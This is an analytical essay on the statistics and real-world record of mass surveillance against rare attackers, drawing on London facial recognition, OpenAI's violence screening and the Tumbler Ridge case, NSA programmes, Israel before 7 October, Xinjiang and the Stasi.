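Live facial recognition in London makes far fewer mistakes. Police compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which in 2026 usually held 17,000 to 18,700 people. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which run from January to 16 October, add up to about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts. Officers confirmed 17 of those alerts as false, about one for every 270,000 faces.

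If software could recognise attackers with that false positive rate and 99 per cent sensitivity, it would flag about 30,000 innocent people and 8,118 attackers in the global example, so more than one flag in five would be right.

But the London software's task is easier than detecting a plan to kill. It has a photograph of each person it is looking for, and a face changes little between the photograph and the street, whereas there is no reference picture for an intention. Developers can also test a face-matching system on thousands of people whose identities they know. Officers can often settle a doubtful match within minutes by checking who the person is, but no document can prove that someone has no plan to kill. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the software scanned more than 470,000 passers-by and produced one false alert. Officers quickly recognised the mistake and let the person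 go, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

The base rate in London is also far more favourable, with about one face in 1,600 producing a correct alert, compared with one attacker per million people in the example. In a trial at London railway stations, where there was almost nobody to find, police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and got one false match and no arrests from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The software's false positive rate was no worse than on the streets, since the Metropolitan Police's error rate would produce about two false matches in a crowd of that size. By June, when the police had scanned 330,000 faces, every alert had been false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial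 recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

London's record is little help in estimating sensitivity, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past the cameras without causing an alert. False matches may also affect some racial groups more than others. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly matched were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether they are right depends on the proportion of black people among those who walked past the cameras. If it was half, and everyone faced the same risk of a false match, at least eight of the ten would be black about 5 per cent of the time. If it was a fifth, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

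Scans of private messages for child abuse images also look mostly for known targets, using the kind of image matching that Apple once planned. American companies report what they find to a US clearing house, which passes the reports to police abroad. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received more than 200,000 of these reports in 2024 and judged nearly half irrelevant under German criminal law.

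This shows that the police can receive a great many useless reports even when the software is searching for known images. It does not mean that the software was wrong in nearly half of the cases, since a picture may be illegal in one country and legal in another, and some reports come from users. It is also not a false positive rate, which would have to count the billions of innocent messages that nobody reports. Mistakes are more likely when software searches for new images, or for adults grooming children, because it has to interpret what it finds.

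### Screening the same people every day

If the freedom tags' software judged every wearer afresh each day, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise 8.2 million false alarms a day, or 3 billion a year. If these fell on people at random, 31 per cent of the population would face at least one within a year. More likely, the software would repeatedly flag the same people, such as chemistry teachers and farmers. To limit false alarms to 8.2 million a year, it would need a false positive rate of one in 365,000 for each daily judgement, somewhat lower than London's rate per face.

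Repeated screening also gives the software more chances to catch an attacker. If attackers need 30 days to prepare, a daily check that detects only 14 per cent of active attackers would catch 99 per cent of them by the end of that period. This assumes that each day's result is independent of the others. If an attacker does the same unremarkable laboratory work each day, software that misses it the first time will probably keep missing it.

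On most days, most attackers would not be preparing anything. If each of the 8,200 attackers spent one month of a decade preparing, about 68 would be active on an average day. The targets of a daily screening for preparations would then be fewer than one person in a hundred million.

With so many alarms, the police would have to choose whom to investigate. The computational scientist William Press showed in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009) that checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are works no better than choosing them at random, if the police keep no record of whom they have already cleared.

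Suppose there is one attacker among 1,000 travellers, and ten of the travellers are each 100 times as likely as any of the others to be that attacker. If inspectors keep no record of whom they have checked, choosing travellers at random takes an average of 1,000 checks to find the attacker. Choosing in proportion to suspicion also takes an average of 1,000. It finds the attacker quickly if he is one of the ten, but takes far longer if he is not, because the inspectors keep rechecking the same innocent people. Press found that the best method without such records is to choose in proportion to the square root of suspicion. Each of the ten is then ten times as likely as any of the others to be checked, and the average falls to about 600.

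Good records change the result. Inspectors who started with the ten suspicious travellers and used records to avoid checking anybody twice would need about 254 checks on average. A state that made everyone wear a tag would keep records, so Press's result is a weaker objection to the Panopticon than to random searches at an airport. But a person whom the police cleared in March could begin preparing an attack in June, and records help less the faster clearances go out of date.

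### Why further checks help, and when they stop helping

A single flag doesn't have to lead to an arrest. If Bostrom's freedom officers base each further check on different evidence, every check that also flags the person multiplies the odds that they are an attacker.

Suppose that two further checks, a closer look at the recordings and then an interview, each correctly identify 99 per cent of the attackers who reach them and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the innocent people. The table below compares the case where the checks make independent mistakes with the case where a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the software have some trait that causes every later check to flag them too.

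| People still under suspicion | Innocent, independent mistakes | Innocent, some shared mistakes | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software's flag | 8.2 million | 8.2 million | 8,118 |
| After a closer look at the recordings | 82,000 | 894,000 | 8,037 |
| After an interview | 820 | 821,000 | 7,956 |

If the mistakes are independent, nine out of ten people still under suspicion after the interview are attackers. This largely answers the objection that the police would spend nearly all their time on innocent people, although an official would still have looked through the recordings of 8.2 million people. But if a tenth of the original false alarms share a cause, only about one suspect in a hundred is an attacker, and more checks of the same kind would hardly help. A journalist who travels like a courier will look just as suspicious to a second program that studies travel. An interview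 about the journalist's work would probably remove the suspicion, because it provides different evidence.

Bostrom's idea of showing an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens is also a second check. It would work very well if the citizens judged independently. If each had only a 20 per cent chance of recognising a real attack, at least ten would recognise it 99.8 per cent of the time. If each wrongly suspected 2 per cent of innocent wearers, only about one innocent feed in 29,000 would get the ten votes needed to send it to the authorities. If each wrongly suspected 5 per cent, about one innocent feed in 35 would be sent, and at 10 per cent, more than half would be.

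But all 100 citizens would watch the same recording, so anything that looked sinister to one would probably look sinister to many. With 8.2 million false alarms a day, each judged by 100 people, the average person on Earth would also have to judge a recording every ten days.

Further checks also raise the number of attackers missed, from 82 to 244 in the table, because anyone a later check clears goes free. The state could miss fewer by running two different programs on the whole population and investigating anyone flagged by either. If each program independently missed 1 per cent of attackers, together they would miss fewer than one of the 8,200, but they would produce about twice as many false alarms for later checks to sort out. If half of the 82 missed attackers had done nothing unusual, however, both programs would miss those 41.

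### Seeing the act itself

Base-rate arguments are most damaging to systems that predict what kind of person someone is. A tag would film what people do, and an act can be much better evidence than a profile. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* points out that the difficulty of finding something rare also depends on how closely it resembles its surroundings. A needle is easy to find if it looks different from everything around it, but very hard to find if it is a bamboo needle in a pile of bamboo shoots.

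In "easy nukes", the state could forbid everyone from putting the metal, glass and battery together. Hardly anybody would do this by accident. If only one innocent person in a billion did something that looked the same, there would be about eight false alarms worldwide, and nearly every flag would be correct. The difficulty would be intervening in time, since an attacker might assemble the materials only moments before the explosion.

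With a pathogen, the early steps take longer but look much more like ordinary work. Suppose 8.2 million people grow microbes for legitimate reasons, and all 8,200 attackers have to grow them too. If the software watched only people who grow microbes, the base rate would rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand. With the original error rates, it would flag about 8,200 innocent people and 8,118 attackers, so about half of the people it flagged would be attackers.

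Assuming that the error rates would stay the same is probably too generous. The false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is an average over the whole population, including billions of people who never do anything resembling an attack. Most of the false alarms might come from people who grow microbes. If the software already flagged all 8.2 million of them, watching only them would leave precision at one in a thousand. To do better, the software would have to detect something that an attacker does and a legitimate microbiologist does not.

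## What happened when AI companies screened their users for violence

ChatGPT is the closest thing to a real test of these calculations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used it every week. The company's software searches conversations for signs that somebody is planning violence, staff review what it flags, and in the worst cases they call the police. This resembles the procedure Bostrom imagined, but it is much milder than a freedom tag because users choose what to type and can stop at any time.

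### How OpenAI screens conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software analyses what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and dismisses the case, acts on it or escalates it.
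3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.
4. A few cases go to a more detailed investigation, which rates the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI therefore has a lower threshold for banning a user than for referring one, and it does not refer most of the users it bans for violence.

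*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes some milder responses that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks. This restriction works even on attackers the software has not identified, but it also affects historians and journalists.

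OpenAI has few reviewers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, mentions a "small team" that reads conversations about harming others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. If one user in a thousand triggered a flag each week, and each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 1,900 full-time reviewers. A small team can manage only if the software flags far fewer people or another program closes most cases before the team sees them.

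Screening also finds only what a company has decided to look for. OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The software scans for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Employees reviewed the conversations and the company banned the account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. OpenAI did not tell the police. It thought the case did not meet the standard of an "imminent and credible risk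 of serious physical harm to others", which the law professor Michael Geist quotes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 the owner of the account, by then 18, killed eight people: two relatives, and five students and an educational assistant at the local school. The shooter then committed suicide at the school (Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). About 25 people were injured.

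The shooter evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine *Mother Jones*, has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged that account and has had no answer, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The software detected the danger in June 2025, but nobody outside the company can say whether it did so again before the attack.

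OpenAI has since admitted, in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would now refer the first account to the police. It had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI wrote in the letter that it had made the change "several months ago", but did not answer when asked for the exact date. The wording suggests that the change came before the killings. If so, OpenAI did not apply the new criteria to this old case in time.

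In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter that appeared in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

The flag, the review, the ban and the decision not to call the police are established, but what happened inside the company is still in dispute. British Columbia announced on 21 September that it had sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these allegations. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police.

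The lawsuit also claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which will be harder to prove. The police would have had to identify the user, take the conversations seriously, and find something they could lawfully do that would still make a difference eight months later.

Victims and their families had already sued, and 30 witnesses announced claims in September. The premier, David Eby, blamed the new claims on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

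Much of the evidence remains private. OpenAI refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history, and did not comply when British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked about its policies and its software's exchanges with the shooter. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI is now challenging the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

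### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. With 800 million users, that is about one referral per four million users in a quarter, or one per million in a year. The yearly rate happens to match Bostrom's guess at the proportion of would-be destroyers, but it measures how often the company decided to call the police, not how many users were dangerous.

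The number of referrals is also tiny compared with the amount of violence in the world. Roughly five or six people per 100,000 die by homicide each year. If ChatGPT's users killed at that rate, they would commit about 11,000 homicides a quarter, and even if every referral had prevented one, OpenAI would have prevented only about 2 per cent of them. Any system that reads only what people choose to write is limited because many killings are unplanned and many killers would never mention their plans to a chatbot.

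OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* figures. That is about 300 times as many per quarter as the violence referrals. US law requires companies to report such material, and possessing it is usually a crime in itself. But a violent conversation is often legal, and the reviewer has to predict what the user will do next.

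OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate what share of the referred users were planning violence (precision). Calculating the share of users planning violence who were referred (sensitivity) would also require a count of those OpenAI missed.

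OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans. One of the most useful figures would be the number of people it banned for violent content but did not refer, and who it later learned had attacked somebody.

### When a referral led to an arrest

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him.

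He spent 54 days in custody before a release order on 13 August required him to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. These dates suggest he was arrested around the third week of June, so OpenAI referred him before the start of the quarter whose total his case was supposed to illustrate.

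The case shows that an American company's referral can reach police in another country in time for them to act. It is much less certain that the referral saved the boy's life. When police stop someone before an attack, a real plotter and a man who only wrote terrible things can look the same afterwards, so even complete arrest records would give only an approximate figure for precision. A conviction would help, but it could depend on the same conversations that led to the arrest, and it would not show that the suspect would have carried out the plan.

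### What hindsight hides

In the Tumbler Ridge case, it seems that OpenAI's detection worked on the first account but its threshold was wrong, and the company's own letter supports this. Whether the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and led to no violence. OpenAI has not published that number.

Suppose the company bans 10,000 such accounts a year and one of their owners would go on to kill eight people. If it referred them all to the police and two officers spent two hours on each visit, the visits would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 22 full-time officers. Even if a visit always prevented the attack, it would take 1,250 visits to save one life. Many governments would pay for that, since it is less than three years of one officer's work. The greater harm would be to the 9,999 people who had no plan to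 kill, some of whom the police might detain as they did the farmer.

If the one real attacker would otherwise release a pathogen that killed a million people, the same visits would save an average of 100 lives each. A sensible threshold for school shootings would then be far too high. But attackers of that kind are probably much rarer.

The word "imminent" causes a separate problem. A shooter who already has a gun can act within hours, so waiting for signs of an immediate attack makes some sense. Somebody preparing a pathogen might need months, and the best time to intervene would be early, before an attack is imminent. A monitoring system for catastrophic weapons would need a rule based on how serious the preparations are and how much time remains to stop them. OpenAI's looser criteria no longer require the user to say when an attack will happen, but the April policy still refers to imminent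 harm.

Lawsuits push companies towards more referrals. Relatives of people killed in an attack can sue a company for not calling the police, while a user whom the police question for an hour about a violent short story has less reason to sue. British Columbia's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Stronger liability might have led OpenAI to report the June account, but it would also make companies report more harmless users, because it would not make their software better at recognising killers. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. Companies could do both, and without transparency nobody can tell whether the extra reports help.

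### A service that people can leave

Closing an account stops the company from reading what the user writes next. After June 2025, OpenAI could have learned more about the shooter only by noticing that the new account belonged to the same person. Compulsory monitoring would have an advantage here, because a state that suspected somebody wearing a freedom tag would watch them more closely, and the wearer could not start again under another name.

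OpenAI has only the conversation, so it could mistake a novelist for an attacker, or miss someone who is preparing an attack but asks only about homework. A tag would also show what the person does, such as buying a weapon or travelling to the target. That extra evidence could rule out many false alarms, though officials would have to look into people's homes to get it.

Screening chatbot conversations may work partly because people do not think of the chatbot as a police informant. Some tell it things they would not tell a friend. Publicity about referrals could lead users to say less or switch to models that nobody monitors, and those with something to hide have the most reason to switch. People wearing a freedom tag would know from the start that the state was listening, so the state might never hear the kind of confession that OpenAI's software flagged in June 2025.

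## What past mass surveillance did against rare plots

Some governments have watched whole populations without their consent, and part of what they found is known from leaks, inquiries and opened archives. The American and Israeli cases are closest to Bostrom's problem because the agencies were looking for planned attacks. The Chinese and East German cases are better evidence about side effects, since the authorities were largely looking for disloyalty.

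### American phone records

From late 2001 the NSA collected American telephone records in bulk, and from 2006 it did so under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. It obtained nearly all the call records held by certain telephone companies, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

*Statement of David Medine* (2014) describes how the NSA searched these records. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency. An analyst had to start from a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one starting number would lead to about 420,000 phones.

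The NSA collected data on almost everybody but searched outwards from people it already suspected. It did not use this programme to look for suspicious patterns among all Americans, as a freedom tag would.

After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013, President Obama said that NSA surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. The intelligence agencies' list had 54 cases, but only 12 of them involved the phone records. The Board examined those 12 with access to classified files. In five, the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven, they added or confirmed details, most of which the FBI had obtained independently. In four, they produced quick leads in an urgent investigation, but none of these helped to stop an attack. (Some cases belong to more than one group.)

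The Board found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The government said the database let investigators move faster, but the FBI waited two months to tap Moalin's phone after the NSA linked him to a Somali number.

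*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a 2014 study by the Washington think tank New America, covers 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism after 9/11, all of them recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The NSA's bulk phone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four of the 225. Most cases began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence.

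Lawfare, a national security website, published a response that called the study "fatally flawed". The study's reliance on court records and press reports is a clear limitation, because these often leave out secret surveillance. For 62 of the 225 people, the study could not establish what had started the investigation. The Board's finding supports the same conclusion and is stronger evidence, because the Board's members could see the secret files.

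Two of the Board's five members nevertheless opposed ending the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme needs a longer-term test than whether it has already stopped an unknown plot. This matters for very rare attacks, because a programme that caught an average of one otherwise invisible plot every 20 years would still have a 70 per cent chance of catching none in seven years. The record is therefore good evidence that the programme did little against ordinary terrorism, which is fairly common, but much weaker evidence about an attack that might come once in a century.

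Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the NSA request records from the companies instead. In 2020 the Board reported that this replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

### Watching foreign targets

Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is narrower. Agencies can collect the content of messages, but only by targeting individual foreigners believed to be outside the United States.

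In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States wrote to ask how to mix the ingredients of an explosive. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. New America thinks officials exaggerated the NSA's part in this case. Still, it is a clear example of surveillance exposing a would-be attacker the FBI had not identified. It worked because Zazi wrote to an address the NSA was already watching. The phone records only helped corroborate information about an accomplice, months after the police had broken up the plot.

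The Board reviewed Section 702 separately in 2014 and found that surveillance under it had led to "well over 100 arrests", according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Surveillance Led to 100 Arrests*. In about 30 cases, the surveillance provided the first lead to an unknown operative or plot. In 2023 the Board again judged Section 702 highly valuable, against cyberattacks and other foreign threats as well as terrorism. Its members disagreed about how to restrict searches for Americans' messages.

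The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). This figure shows how much officials use the material, but not how many attacks it prevents.

Comparing the two programmes is an imperfect test of targeted versus bulk collection, because Section 702 also let analysts read messages, while the phone programme gave them only the numbers and times of calls. But both depended on a known suspect. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, about one for every 22,000 people outside the United States. It would miss an attacker who was not a target and never contacted one.

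Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A court reportedly approved a one-year order in March. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

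In November the heads of US intelligence and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Two leading Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

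### Gaza before 7 October 2023

Israel had much more information about the 7 October 2023 attack from Gaza than the NSA's phone records could have supplied. It intercepted calls, flew drones over the territory, and lined the border with cameras and sensors. The Israeli army estimates that more than 5,000 people crossed from Gaza that day in three waves. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

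About 5,000 of Gaza's 2.2 million inhabitants, or roughly one in 440, took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. That base rate is more than 2,000 times Bostrom's figure of one in a million, and the attackers had trained together for years, so surveillance should have found this plot more easily than almost any other.

The army published its main investigations in February 2025, and Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, released a summary of its own a few days later. They show that the agencies had collected several important signs:

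- They had the attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall". Versions reached the Shin Bet in 2018 and 2022. Officers treated the plan as an ambition that Hamas could not carry out, and did not prepare for it.
- They had seen Hamas train for raids across the border. The *New York Times* reporters Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman revealed in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023) that an intelligence analyst had warned in July 2023 that one exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.
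- On the night before the attack, they noticed that people in Gaza had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would work on Israeli networks. Similar cards had come on before without an attack following.

Senior officers discussed these signs by telephone during the night. They thought Hamas was probably holding an exercise or preparing to defend itself, and some worried that a visible response would expose an intelligence source. The Shin Bet sent a small team to the border, which might have been enough against a raid by a few gunmen.

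These decisions were based on a belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. The army's investigators traced that belief back years. The army also thought Hamas could invade at no more than eight points along the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

Such a belief can outweigh good evidence. Suppose the officers put the odds of an invasion on any given night at 1 to 10,000, and the SIM cards and other signs were 100 times more likely before an invasion than on an ordinary night. The odds would rise only to 1 to 100, and most people would not act on them. The officers' main mistake was their starting estimate, which they should have raised when they obtained the plan and saw Hamas rehearse it.

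Israel also had gaps in what it collected. In 2022, its eavesdropping unit stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it considered the work a waste of effort. But a panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's investigations in November 2025, concluded that the army had exceptionally good intelligence and still failed to give a warning.

The army and the Shin Bet were investigating their own conduct, so their findings should be treated with caution. Hindsight also makes the signs easier to pick out from the many other plans and exercises in the same files. Even so, the admissions are more credible because they damage the agencies that made them, and the plan itself is hard to dismiss.

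### Xinjiang's policing platform

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform looks for unknown suspects in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 25 million people. It draws on data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Its main targets are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use with the platform. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), it worked with the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse-engineer the app and find out what data it requests and what triggers an alert. The design shows what the authorities wanted to know, but not how often each trigger led to an arrest.

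The app lists 36 types of people for officers to pay attention to, including those who have collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It classes 51 network tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Other grounds for investigation include using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours, and using a phone registered to someone else. After an electricity alert, an officer goes to ask for an explanation, such as new appliances or welding equipment.

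A bomb-maker might do some of these things, but so might millions of other people. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to counter real terrorism did not seem to be a central goal of the system.

The best figures on what followed an alert come from a leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019). In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. The authorities detained two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", which meant internment, and placing 706 in criminal detention.

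China's own statistics suggest that few of the people the platform flagged were terrorists. In March 2019, the government reported that Xinjiang had arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014, but the platform had flagged almost twice as many people in part of the region in a single week. Human Rights Watch later found that officials had cited terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the more than 2,000 detainees on a leaked list from Aksu prefecture.

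Estimates of the number of people interned run to a million or more. The number interned because of the platform is unknown, since local officials also drew up lists by other means.

The Chinese government considers the campaign a success. According to the same paper, Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack, after many in the preceding decades. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the state controls reporting from the region, but no large attack there after 2016 is well documented.

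If the claim is true, the platform may have contributed, but it arrived alongside other measures. From 2016 a new regional leadership built thousands of small police stations, set up checkpoints and confiscated passports, and in 2017 it began to fill the camps. If a government locks up a large share of a region's young men and frightens the rest, attacks will probably fall even if its software chooses people badly. To separate the effects of the software and the detentions, researchers would need similar districts that had one without the other, and no such comparison is available.

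### What the Stasi did to trust

East Germany offers some evidence on Bostrom's suggestion that monitoring could make people trust each other more. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the Stasi's effects in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021).

The economists compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. These counties were usually similar in other ways but could have very different numbers of informants, because some district offices recruited much more heavily than others. Simply comparing heavily and lightly monitored places could have been misleading, since the Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already discontented. To reduce the influence of whatever made an individual county attract attention, the economists used the general level of spying in each district to predict the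 level in its border counties.

The differences were large. In the 1980s the informants run by local offices made up about 0.4 per cent of the population in an average county, but the share ranged from roughly one person in 800 to one in 100. (These figures are lower than the national ratio because other parts of the Stasi ran informants too.)

In surveys after reunification, people from the more heavily monitored counties had less trust in strangers and institutions. They also had lower incomes, spent more time unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. These effects lasted long after the Stasi was gone. The study design is convincing, but it depends on nothing else relevant having differed across the district borders, and East German districts also administered parts of the economy.

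This is evidence against Bostrom's suggestion, but the two systems differ in important ways. The Stasi was not mainly looking for ordinary criminals, so its surveillance gave citizens little protection from each other. It also relied on persuading people to betray colleagues and friends. Software known to watch everybody equally would not need informants posing as friends.

Mass surveillance could make attacks harder to prevent if it reduced trust in the police. Many of the terrorism investigations that New America examined began with tips from families or other members of the public. People who distrust the police are less likely to report a relative whose behaviour worries them, so a monitoring system would have to find enough plots to make up for the tips it discouraged.

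### Would continuous video and current AI have helped?

Supporters of a High-tech Panopticon can reply that none of these governments had continuous video of everyone, or software able to analyse it. This reply is strongest against the record of the phone programme. Before Zazi wrote to Pakistan, he had bought large quantities of hydrogen peroxide from beauty-supply shops around Denver and heated chemicals in a hotel room. Call records could not show either activity, but a camera worn around his neck would have filmed both, and current AI could probably have recognised what he was making, even if he had never contacted anyone.

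A language model could have read every message intercepted from Gaza and compared each Hamas exercise with the captured plan, instead of leaving the comparison to one analyst. Video from inside Hamas's tunnels would have shown preparations that drones could not see, but Israel could not make Hamas fighters wear cameras. The colonel who dismissed the analyst's warning could also have dismissed the model's findings. AI would have helped most if its findings had convinced commanders that Hamas was not deterred, or if commanders had agreed beforehand to reinforce the border whenever certain signs appeared together.

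Better software would have corrected some of the mistakes in Xinjiang. With a camera in the house, it could have distinguished a welder's electricity use from a bomb-maker's without a visit from an officer. But more capable AI would also have flagged more people for using WhatsApp or raising money for a mosque, because the authorities had chosen to treat those things as suspicious.

Replacing informants like the Stasi's with cameras could help preserve trust, since nobody would have to wonder whether a friend was secretly reporting to the state. Freedom tags could still undermine that trust, because every friend would be wearing a microphone.

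## How determined attackers adapt

If Najibullah Zazi had known that a camera was filming everything he bought, he might have given up his plot or looked for a less conspicuous way to carry it out.

Even if no attacker adapts, a monitoring system is more likely to catch careless plotters than careful ones. Suppose 100 people are plotting attacks, 90 of them careless and 10 careful, and the system catches 99 per cent of the careless plotters and 30 per cent of the careful ones. It stops about 92 people. Seven of the eight or so who escape are careful, although careful plotters made up only a tenth of the original group.

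This selection effect also distorts what the authorities learn. About 97 per cent of the people they catch are careless, so software trained on past arrests mostly learns how careless plotters behave. The table shows how many plotters would escape if the system improved or if some plotters learned from others' mistakes.

| Change | Careless plotters who escape | Careful plotters who escape | Total |
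|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 |
| The system catches every careless plotter | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The system catches 60 per cent of careful plotters | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Twenty careless plotters become careful | 0.7 | 21 | 21.7 |

In the last row, the share of plotters caught falls from 92 to 78 per cent, although the software is the same. Some of what plotters learn is hard to keep from them, because trials and news reports often explain how the police found the defendant.

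School shootings show a similar pattern. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that suspects in averted attacks had revealed their intentions significantly more often than those who completed one. Some of the difference may come from the records, because researchers are more likely to miss a warning that nobody reported.

### Ways of avoiding notice

The simplest adaptation is to stop using the channels that the authorities monitor. Osama bin Laden lived for more than five years in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without a telephone or internet connection, and sent messages by courier. American intelligence officers spent years identifying one of these couriers, and in 2010 they traced him to the house. US forces killed bin Laden there in May 2011, almost ten years after the 9/11 attacks. His precautions worked for a long time, but he still wanted to direct an organisation,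 so he had to depend on couriers, who could be followed.

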